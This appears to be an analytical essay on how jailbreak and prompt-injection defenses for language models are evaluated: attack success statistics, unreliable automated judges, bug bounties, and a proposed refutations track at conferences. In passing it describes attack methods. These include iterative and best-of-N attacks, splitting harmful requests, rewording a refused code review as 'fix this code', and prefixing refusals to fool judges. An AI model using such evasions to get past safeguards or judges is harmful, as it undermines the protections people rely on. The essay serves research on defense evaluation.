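The lack of wider confirmation matters because attack papers can be wrong, as the faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning showed. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring program. However, four of their twelve results depend mainly on an attacking model that they made by applying reinforcement learning to a closed model without safety training, so outsiders cannot repeat those experiments exactly. The evidence is stronger for the defenses that both the search and the human participants defeated, since two independent methods are unlikely to share the same mistake.

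### Comparison with the attacks on image defenses

| Paper | What it attacked | Techniques | How it presents itself | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 image defenses, 7 of them broken | partly new | explanation of a shared flaw | ICML 2018 (best paper award) |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 image defenses | existing | guide to adaptive attacks | NeurIPS 2020 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 12 language models and the Claude family | simple, adapted to each model | warning about leading models | ICLR 2025 |
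| Nasr and colleagues | 12 language-model defenses | existing, on a larger scale | case for harder testing | USENIX Security 2026 |

Nasr and colleagues state that they propose no fundamentally new attack and that existing ideas, applied with care, are enough. Tramèr and colleagues made nearly the same point to a NeurIPS reviewer in 2020, as evidence that the original tests were poor. The argument is a little weaker this time, because few defense authors in 2024 could have trained a dedicated attacking model or recruited hundreds of people, whereas anyone could have run PGD with more steps in 2019. It still holds for the seven external defenses in the table that were tested with the automated search, because that search usually took only a few dozen tries when it worked.

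The 2020 study shows how to design an attack for a particular defense, while the 2025 paper describes one general loop in which an attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, keeps the best and revises them. The 2025 paper then reports fairly briefly how each defense did, with some explanation for each family of defenses. For the training defenses, it cites a lesson from image classifiers that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect against new ones. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues gave real robustness because it searched for new attacks throughout training, which would tell a designer what to try next. For the prompting defenses, the paper reports no measurable difference between the attacks that worked with the defense and those that worked without it, which suggests that there was hardly any mechanism to explain.

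## Why jailbreak defenses are hard to judge in review

Reviewers of image defenses often missed weak tests even though they had a fixed limit on pixel changes, an objective test of success, a standard attack in PGD, and usually a model that others could download or retrain. Reviewers of jailbreak defenses can't count on any of these.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that attacks and defenses for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones for image classifiers. ICML published their paper in 2026. Two of its four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking image defenses.

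### What reviewers of image defenses could rely on

Image defenses needed a limit on pixel changes because changing an image enough can change the right answer. A jailbreak defense has to stop the model from explaining how to build a bomb no matter what the user types, so an attack can use any input. Attackers have used role-play, strings of gibberish and extremely long prompts, and with open models they can also retrain the model or delete parts of it.

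Jailbreak evaluations need some limit on which attacks count. If the attacker pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the attacker has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues find no agreed rule for excluding such cases, so a reviewer can't say whether an attack was fair.

"Harmful" also has no formal definition. Early jailbreak researchers searched the output for stock phrases, and most now use another language model to judge it. People have trouble judging it too, since someone without expert knowledge can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. In 2026, people even disputed whether a well-known jailbreak was one at all. On his weblog, Willison quotes the security specialist Kate Moussouris, who says that researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to review some code for security issues, and it refused. According to her, they then asked it to "fix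 this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the result into scripts that test the patches. Willison writes that this "jailbreak" got the model banned under an export control, and he agrees with Moussouris that the ban was absurd, because coding models are supposed to fix bugs.

It is easier to judge whether a prompt injection succeeded than whether a jailbreak did. If the attacker wants an assistant to send an email, for example, a program can check whether the assistant sent it.

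Many of the most important models are closed, and their developers update them without notice. A paper may report an attack on a system that no longer exists by the time a reviewer reads the paper. The system may also include hidden filters, so nobody outside the company knows which part stopped an attack or let it through.

There is no equivalent of PGD either, because text is made of separate tokens that can't be changed gradually, and no formula measures harmfulness. Researchers instead optimise a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins "Sure, I can help you with that", and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. Reviewers therefore can't ask for a test with the standing that AutoAttack had for image classifiers.

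Rando and colleagues also consider objections to their view. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally taken up real ones. On this view, the pixel limit was always artificial, and researchers could invent a similar limit for text, such as allowing only a prefix of fixed length. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not find the right label. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see this as progress in the average case, with little change in the worst case.

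### What a low success rate means

A defense paper often reports the share of prompts on a fixed list that get past the defense. A rate of 1% sounds low, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in 100 attempts and about 99% in 500. One success is enough for an attacker who needs the instructions only once, even though nearly all the attempts fail.

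Independence is a reasonable assumption when the attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly and the model chooses its words partly at random. It is a poor assumption across different requests, because a model guards some subjects better than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance, 100 attempts at each request will succeed on 63% of them. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half none, the figure is 43%. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, it stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. Differences between requests can only lower the figure, since

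$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k,$$

where the average runs over requests. For an attacker who merely repeats, 63% is therefore a ceiling.

Some prompts are much less likely than others to jailbreak a model, even after many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined 159 prompts from the benchmark HarmBench. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase, but the average over all prompts shrinks much more slowly, because a few prompts almost never succeed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to this variation. From 100 samples, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler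 method. Defense papers could report such a curve instead of a single rate, and reviewers could reasonably ask for it.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack assistants in 21 scenarios, with the attackers reading each reply before trying again. The attack success rate was 0–1% on the first attempt and between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds. Some of this rise needs no learning, since 15 independent attempts at 1% each would give 14%. But if the first-attempt rate was nearer zero, adaptation explains most of the rise. The averages also hid large differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the attackers beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%.

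### Why a fixed list is weak evidence

The prompts on a fixed list are not a random sample of what attackers will do, and many are variations on a few old tricks. If fifty prompts use the same trick, a defense that blocks the trick blocks all fifty, and a reviewer learns little more from fifty failed attacks than from one. The defense's designers may also have trained it on the same prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

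Even a list of independent prompts can rule out only common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 1% with 95% probability. Detecting a rate of one in 100,000 with the same probability would take about 300,000. AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520. If the failure rate is 0.5%, all 520 prompts are about fourteen times more likely to fail than if it is 1%, but they are only 1.3 times more likely to fail at a rate of 0.05% than at 0.1%. A list of that size therefore can't support a developer's claim to have halved a rare kind of failure.

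Strong attacks also provide more evidence in Kaur's calculation. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break a weak defense 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the defense is strong rise ninefold. To get as much evidence from a fixed list of prompts, where each prompt breaks a weak defense 0.1% of the time and a strong one 0.05% of the time, a tester would need to see the defense block about 4,400 prompts in a row. These percentages are invented to illustrate why one serious attempt to break a defense can provide more evidence than thousands of old prompts. An attack that beats every defense equally often provides no such evidence, because its success rate doesn't distinguish good defenses from bad ones.

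Success rates from different papers may not measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for the older GCG attack. GCG had one attempt at each request, while the new attack had 392 and counted as successful if the most promising response was harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. With the randomness of the model's output turned up, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on this model, the best, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. The 83% is also partly due to a badly chosen list of harmful requests, which included one for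 tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, a new jailbreak hasn't shown much if it doesn't clearly do better than repeating plain requests.

### How often automated judges are wrong

All these calculations depend on being able to tell a successful jailbreak from a failed one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority opinion of three people on 596 model responses. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were general chat models instructed to grade. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

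| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate on the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

An author could thus report 53% or 3% for identical outputs. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may do much better. The chat models were also easy to fool. When Gao put a sentence of refusal before harmful answers they had correctly flagged, they reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts. The classifier almost never changed its verdict in this test, but a gradient attack using its public parameters reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

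A judge can also distort a comparison while being equally accurate on both systems. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It misses more harm on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. A reader would conclude that one system was safer.

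*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of human labels, covering 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful, though the paper prints this percentage beside the wrong group. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. That result is less alarming than the title suggests, because the researchers labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged and so left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the output in such tests.

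False alarms are most damaging when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one recorded success is about 63%. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so false alarms can inflate its success rate the most. In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues found that Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

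Defense authors can benefit from judge errors too. A workshop version of their argument, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes a defense that runs the judge internally and blocks whatever it flags. The same judge would then score the defense as perfectly safe, even if it let through harmful outputs that the judge can't recognise. A reviewer can guard against much of this by asking for human labels on a sample of the outputs, as Gao recommends.

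### Are more jailbreak papers worth publishing?

Some researchers think conferences already accept too many attacks on language models. Javier Rando, the lead author of the ICML paper, argues this in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 essay in ICLR Blogposts. He compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams worked for small gains on a shared benchmark. He says the typical paper takes a model known to be vulnerable and raises the attack's success rate by 5% with a variation on a known method, often a new fictional scenario. He adds that researchers still test models with the original GCG attack instead of its slightly better successors, which suggests that the successors added little.

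The argument for re-testing defenses is that published claims about them sometimes turn out to be wrong, as with the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. If nobody publishes such tests, companies and other researchers may build on defenses that don't work. They need to know that a defense fails, whether or not the attack is new.

The two positions are closer than the essay's title suggests. Rando says a jailbreak paper at a main conference should expose a weakness in a model or defense that somebody claims is robust, and he gives Circuit Breakers as an example of a suitable target. He also thanks Carlini and Tramèr for comments, and both later co-wrote the paper on the twelve defenses, including Circuit Breakers.

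Researchers still disagree about whether breaking a patch, meaning a defense built to stop a particular attack, deserves publication. Rando sees very little contribution in showing that a small change to the attack gets past the patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. But the attack's technique alone can't settle the question, because the value of the result also depends on what the defense's designers claimed. Suppose a paper presents a filter that stops 99% of the role-play jailbreaks on a list, and somebody gets past it by rewording them. The attack adds almost nothing if the designers claimed only to block that list, but if they claimed to stop role-play jailbreaks in general, it refutes their claim, and readers of the original paper need to know.

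Novelty is easy to check, and requiring a new technique does remove many redundant papers, such as another jailbreak that uses a fictional scenario. But it also removes needed re-tests that apply known attacks to published defenses. A reviewer with this requirement might still accept a new search algorithm that raises attack success by a few points on a model nobody thought was safe. It would make more sense to ask which published claim the result contradicts, and whether the attack does better than repeating the plain request.

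Rando and colleagues suggest another way to sort papers, based on why the research was done. They recognise two valid reasons, exposing real security problems and advancing scientific understanding, and want authors to state their reason and reviewers to judge the paper by it. An attack on a widely used system could then be valuable even without a precise definition of harm, while a scientific paper would need a narrower problem that others can measure. A re-test of an undeployed academic defense fits the scientific category better, but only if the original paper made a claim precise enough to test.

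Rando's essay also includes objections from colleagues. One is that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work, so reviewers should help decide. Another is that people learn from writing even incremental papers and may later do more important work. Rando largely agrees with the second objection but would prefer that people learn on more promising problems.

### Checks outside peer review

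Public challenges can do some of the testing that reviewers can't. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a defended version of Claude. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the challenge had eight levels, on which participants had to get answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. In eight days 339 people held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak.

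No conference could have arranged a test of that size. It showed that the system could be broken, but it did not give a success rate. Dividing four teams by 300,000 chats would be meaningless, because participants learned as they went and many chats were probably steps towards an attack. The challenge also covered only one system and one group of subjects. If nobody had won, readers would have known only that 339 people failed in eight days.

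Later programs are more restricted. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on an unreleased system, again only for such weapons. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made its bounty program for biological risks private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Private programs make dangerous findings easier to control but harder for outsiders to check. Coverage has been uneven. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed no program at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Google's program excluded jailbreaks. Independent contests fill some of the gaps. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes.

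Outside red-teamers sometimes get much better access than any reviewer. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute internal policy guidance, models without guardrails and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. Testers with that access can find out which part of a system failed. To compare companies, the research group FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Cost is a more useful measure than a success rate on a fixed list because it accounts for repeated attempts. The failed attacks are also some evidence that deployed defenses have improved, though a better attack might still succeed.

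Developers also publish their own safety tests, but they choose the prompts, the judge and the number of attempts. A reviewer would question all three choices in a defense paper, and readers of a company's report have the same reasons to question them.

These checks mostly concern commercial models. A defense that exists only as a conference paper and code usually has no company to pay a bounty for breaking it, and a jailbreak of Claude or Gemini does not correct the paper's claims.

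## The proposal for a refutations track at machine learning conferences

Bounties and contests test commercial products but do not correct false claims in conference papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that the large machine-learning conferences open a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track for peer-reviewed corrections of earlier papers. The proposal appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. They argue that conferences accept flawed papers and have no process for correcting them, that better reviewing will not solve the problem, and that the outlets critics currently use carry little weight.

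### The evidence that conferences need one

The fourteen authors describe five disputes to show that conferences accept flawed work. Two are about winners of ICML's Outstanding Paper award: *Privacy for Free* in 2022, and a 2023 paper on an optimization method whose main result, according to Francesco Orabona, was already eight years old. A third is about a formula that OpenAI researchers presented as exact, although it is only an upper bound. The other two are about whether neural networks develop brain-like representations on their own, and whether generative models degrade when developers train them on the output of older models.

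These cases show that conferences accept flawed or contested papers and sometimes give them awards, but not how often. They are also not an independent sample, because Orabona is one of the fourteen authors and others helped write the critiques about brain-like representations and model degradation. The broken defenses would have been stronger evidence, since twelve of the thirteen teams in the 2020 study confirmed that the attacks on their defenses worked.

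After a conference accepts a paper, it has no editorial board that can remove the paper or attach an erratum, and it can't force authors to withdraw it. For example, the ICLR abstracts for two of the defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2018 remain unchanged.

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better reviewing could keep flawed papers out. Reviewers are unpaid. Conferences give the best reviewers free registration and threaten to reject papers by the worst, but rarely do. Reviewers also have only a few weeks, and proving a deep flaw can take much longer. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than ten years.

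This part of the argument is weaker for adversarial defenses than for most subjects. A short checklist could have exposed SABRE's impossible results, but most of the thirteen defenses from 2020 would have passed one, because finding their flaws required running a better attack. The shortage of qualified reviewers would affect a refutations track too, but its reviewers would have an easier job because checking a successful attack takes less skill than devising one.

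The proposal criticizes every outlet that critics have now. Public comments on ICLR submissions attract little notice. Schaeffer once commented that a submission had suppressed contrary evidence, and the area chair rejected it, but ICLR overruled the area chair and made the paper a spotlight. Blogs and social media have no independent referees, and the person with more followers may win the argument. The online journal *Distill* reviewed its articles, but its critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has only 2% as many citations as that paper. Some critics don't publish at all. Keller Jordan found that a new optimizer had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but he reported this only on Twitter because he believed researchers would not value a paper about it.

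The citation figure is weak evidence about venues, because a critique usually interests fewer people than the paper it answers. The proposal acknowledges that some of its evidence is anecdote and personal experience, since peer-reviewed evidence on such critiques is scarce, and that each anecdote probably has two sides. It responds that the track would bring such knowledge into the published record. That is a good reason to run the proposed pilot, but it does not show that a permanent track would work.

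### What the track would publish

The track would be part of conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and organisers would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, as journals do with errata. Its proposers avoided the name "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still not support the paper's conclusion, as is often the case with broken defenses. Athalye and colleagues, for instance, reproduced the accuracy reported for thermometer encoding before breaking the defense with a stronger attack.

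A claim must be definite enough to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint that the designers of InstaHide, a privacy method, called it private without defining privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it. A defense paper that doesn't state a threat model creates the same problem.

Reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it addresses a central claim, and how significant it is. Significance would depend on the criticised paper's influence and on how much the critique changes researchers' understanding.

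The proposal gives the criticised authors a part in the review but leaves the details open. Reviewers might check that these authors know about the objections and have had a chance to answer them, and the authors could publish a reply. The proposal does not specify whether the criticised authors could recommend rejection. They probably shouldn't have that power, because one of the proposal's complaints is about reviewers with ties to the criticised work. The track would also need a deadline for replies. If Carlini had had to wait for SABRE's designers to answer his emails, they could have delayed his critique by not replying.

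The proposal describes two main dangers. The first is petty or hostile submissions, which its authors hope the criteria would exclude. The second is that a refutation may itself be wrong, and the proposal's example is the attack on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the attack paper, reported accuracies of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, which were too low because of a bug. The proposal says the attackers discovered the error themselves, but Fort, one of the defense's designers, found it. The case therefore supports showing a refutation to the criticised authors before publication.

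### The sample submission

Three of the fourteen authors wrote a critique, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), to show what the track might publish. It re-examined *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which had the 18th highest review scores at ICLR 2025 and was selected for an oral presentation. *Turning Up the Heat* introduced min-p, a way of choosing a language model's next token that discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the cut-off is 0.05.

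Nguyen and colleagues had asked people to rate the quality and diversity of generated text, and reported that min-p consistently scored higher than an established method, top-p. The three critics found that the paper had left out a third of the ratings, which were for a second, simpler method. They also replaced the paper's single pooled test with twelve separate ones, one for each combination of two measures, three temperatures and two rival methods. Min-p was significantly better in five of the twelve at the usual 5% level. With twelve tests, some will probably look significant by chance, so the critics lowered the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.4%, which left only one significant difference.

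They then used about 6,000 GPU hours, mostly on a mathematics benchmark, and found that min-p did about as well as the other methods when they tried the same number of settings for each. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings to a table in the final version, removed a claim that 49,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, and ran a second study with human raters. As with honeypots, the criticism came before the paper was final.

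The critique also slightly overstates its findings. Its abstract says the reanalysis "demonstrates" that min-p did not outperform the other methods. But the published test statistics are positive in all twelve comparisons, so min-p had the higher average every time. These ratings are weak evidence for min-p and do not show that it is no better than the other methods. Reviewers on a refutations track could have asked for more cautious wording.

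The critique's origin supports the claim that flawed papers waste researchers' time. Schaeffer (2025) writes in a blog post with the same title that a Stanford doctoral student had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to think that all such methods perform about equally, and that he could make any of them look best by choosing which results to show.

### Would a track help people who break a single defense?

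Schaeffer and colleagues cite several security papers as examples of critique. One is a 2017 preprint in which Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet and another defense. Another is the paper on obfuscated gradients, which won an award in ICML's main track in 2018 and is therefore an awkward example for the claim that critiques need their own track. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that main tracks sometimes publish critiques and even give them awards, but argue that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticized.

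A separate track would probably matter most for short papers. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that breaking a defense no longer seems to need new research ideas, only the rigorous use of known techniques. A main-track reviewer who wants a new technique will therefore often be disappointed, even by a paper that completely refutes a defense.

The proposed criteria would stop reviewers from rejecting papers that break defenses for lacking novelty, but reviewers might reject them for lacking significance instead. Carlini's attacks on AI-Guardian and SABRE were rigorous and refuted each paper's central claim. They might still have scored badly on significance, because few researchers relied on either defense and specialists expected such defenses to fail. The track would help such papers more if significance affected only which ones received awards or talks.

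The track would also be too slow for some refutations. Carlini wanted to release his findings on SABRE before the conference, and peer review would have taken months. The track would be more useful to a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job.

A separate track could also lower the standing of all refutations. Main-track reviewers might tell anyone who breaks a defense to submit elsewhere, as a Euro S&P reviewer did in 2016. The 2018 paper might then have gone to the refutations track and missed the main award. The authors want the track to be equally prestigious, but organisers cannot control how hiring committees will see it. The authors cite the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, partly because researchers had too little incentive to submit such papers to the main track. They offer no evidence on how employers value that track's papers.

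On balance, a refutations track would probably help short papers that break a defense, if conferences also told main-track reviewers not to reject papers for being refutations. Researchers could then still submit broad studies to the main track. NeurIPS's Negative Results category avoids the status problem by keeping refutations in the main track, but many papers that break a single defense are not surprising enough for it.

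### The dispute over "Privacy for Free"

*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022), which won an award at ICML 2022, shows what can happen without such a track. The paper is about dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. Dong, Zhao and Lyu claimed that condensation also protects the people in the original data, because an attacker who sees a network trained on the synthetic images cannot tell whose pictures were in the original set.

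Researchers test this with a membership inference attack, which guesses whether each image was in the training set. The attacker's advantage is

$$2\times(\text{success rate}-50\%),$$

so guessing at random scores 0% and perfect guessing scores 100%. For comparison, Dong and colleagues also trained networks on a small random selection of real images. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, objected that the two methods had faced different tests. These are the attacker's advantages on CIFAR-10:

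| Images in the test | Random selection | Condensed data |
|---|---|---|
| Selected images and an equal number of others | 92.8% | 64.2% |
| The whole dataset | 1.6% | 1.06% |

Dong and colleagues had reported every figure except the 1.6%, which Carlini and colleagues measured. Suppose 25,000 of 50,000 images belong to the original training set, and the network is trained on only 500 of those. An attacker who recognises all 500 gets everything right when the test contains just those and 500 others, so the advantage is 100%. Over the whole dataset, the same attacker can do no better than call every other image a non-member. That gives 25,500 right answers out of 50,000, or 51%, and an advantage of 2%. Random selection therefore looked far less private than condensation mainly because its test was easier for an attacker.

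The difference between 1.6% and 1.06% is well within the margin of error. The top row is less clear. Dong and colleagues disclosed that they had changed the test, and they used a version of condensation that starts from real images rather than from random noise, as in the bottom row. Carlini and colleagues call the two methods comparable in this test, but condensation reduced the attacker's advantage by nearly 29 points on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, condensation raised the advantage from 21% to about 84%. These mixed results do not show that condensation gives privacy for free.

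Condensation also reduced accuracy. The network trained on condensed data classified 59% of images correctly, compared with more than 96% for the best ordinary networks. Earlier researchers had reached 64% and 66% with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can change the result only slightly. Carlini and colleagues built two training sets that differed by a single image, and could tell every time which one had been condensed.

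The proof had a different problem. Dong and colleagues assumed that training produces a model θ from the data T with probability

$$P(\theta\mid T)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell(\theta,x_i)\Big),$$

where ℓ is the loss on one image. Privacy researchers already knew that choosing a model in this way satisfies differential privacy if the loss is bounded. The proof therefore assumed a stronger form of the privacy it was meant to establish.

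Carlini and colleagues posted their rebuttal as a preprint in September 2022, and the track proposal still cited it as a preprint in 2025. Peer-reviewed papers later took up the subject. At the security conference NDSS, Zheng and Li called the claimed link with differential privacy "unfortunately problematic" and proposed two new condensation methods that do guarantee differential privacy. The ICLR paper *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) examined four ways of training on synthetic data, including dataset distillation, which is closely related to condensation. As with defenses, criticism passed review when it came with a new method or covered many existing ones.

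### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

A NeurIPS panel in 2025, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, discussed the proposal together with position papers on AI-generated surveys and on AI policy. The panel's abstract does not announce a new track.

NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR 2018, an official track for 2026. This track is narrower than the proposed one for refutations, and its papers are due to be presented in Sydney between 6 and 13 December. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that such studies are not easily rewarded under the usual standard of novelty, and states that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

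A paper can enter this track only after the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has accepted it and a committee has then checked that it suits the track. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not to those of NeurIPS. Authors get a NeurIPS audience, but not the NeurIPS publication that the proposal would have given them.

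TMLR's reviewers ask whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in it. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, they may not reject a paper because its method is not novel enough, and if they are unsure whether readers would be interested, they should assume so. The objections to the distillation attack in 2016 and to the study of thirteen defenses in 2020 would therefore have been improper at TMLR, at least where they concerned novelty.

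A sound break should usually qualify for acceptance at TMLR. An attack that readers can repeat is convincing evidence, and people who use or study the defense will want to know that it fails. But one example TMLR gives of a weak submission is a class report that re-runs published experiments without any general insight. A paper that only corrected one line of SABRE's code might fall into that category, but it would have a good case if it also explained how to recognise the same mistake in other evaluations. The reproducibility certificate, which the NeurIPS track requires, is harder to get because TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* reserve it for papers that are mainly about reproducing earlier work and that add significant analysis or insight.

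The NeurIPS track also accepts only studies of papers published in top machine-learning conferences and journals from 2025 onwards. This excludes studies of the honeypot defense, AI-Guardian and SABRE. Of the twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, MELON is eligible because it appeared at ICML 2025. Circuit Breakers appeared at NeurIPS 2024, which is too early. DataSentinel is recent enough but ineligible because it appeared at a security conference.

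The new track does not correct the original record either. TMLR can retract its own papers and attach notices to them, but it cannot do this for ICML or ICLR papers, so readers of a broken defense paper may still see no link to the refutation.

### Cryptography gives an award for a break

Cryptographers treat breaking a published scheme as a major contribution. One example is the attack on SIDH, a 2011 method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. SIKE, an encryption system built on SIDH, was a candidate in a project by NIST, the US standards agency, to find systems that can resist quantum computers. NIST advanced SIKE to the project's fourth round on 5 July 2022, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it later that month.

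Castryck and Decru (2023) write in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that the general attacks known before theirs take about p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer, where p is a large prime that the system uses. For the smallest version of SIKE, which has a 434-bit prime, this is about 2^108 steps. Castryck reports in *Efficient key recovery attacks on SIDH* that their attack broke all four versions within hours on one processor core.

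Eurocrypt, a leading cryptography conference, gave the attack its best paper award in 2023. Pope (2023), who co-wrote one of the runners-up, reports in *Eurocrypt 2023* that two further attacks on SIDH received honourable mentions and that all three shared a plenary session. The winning attack relied on a theorem from 1997, so the award did not depend on every part being new. The two later attacks were recognised even though SIDH had already been broken. One dropped an assumption about the system's starting point that the first attack had needed, and the other came with a proof that it always runs efficiently.

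The comparison with adversarial defenses is only partly fair. SIDH had survived eleven years of study, so its failure surprised experts, whereas specialists expect most new defenses to fail. The attack also brought in mathematics that cryptographers hoped to use in new schemes, while researchers learn much less from disabling one line of SABRE's code. One award to an exceptional paper doesn't show how Eurocrypt would treat a short break of an obscure scheme.

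It is also easier to tell when a cryptographic scheme has failed. An attacker who recovers the secret key has broken SIDH, and nobody needs to argue about whether an output was harmful or a small fall in accuracy counts.

The biggest difference between cryptography and machine learning is what happens before anyone adopts a scheme. NIST puts its candidates through several rounds of public scrutiny, so an attack can stop a weak one from becoming a standard. Most academic defenses are not candidates for any standard, and no agency's decision depends on whether they work. Conferences could easily copy Eurocrypt's award, but it would be much harder to give people a comparable reason to attack a defense before others rely on it.
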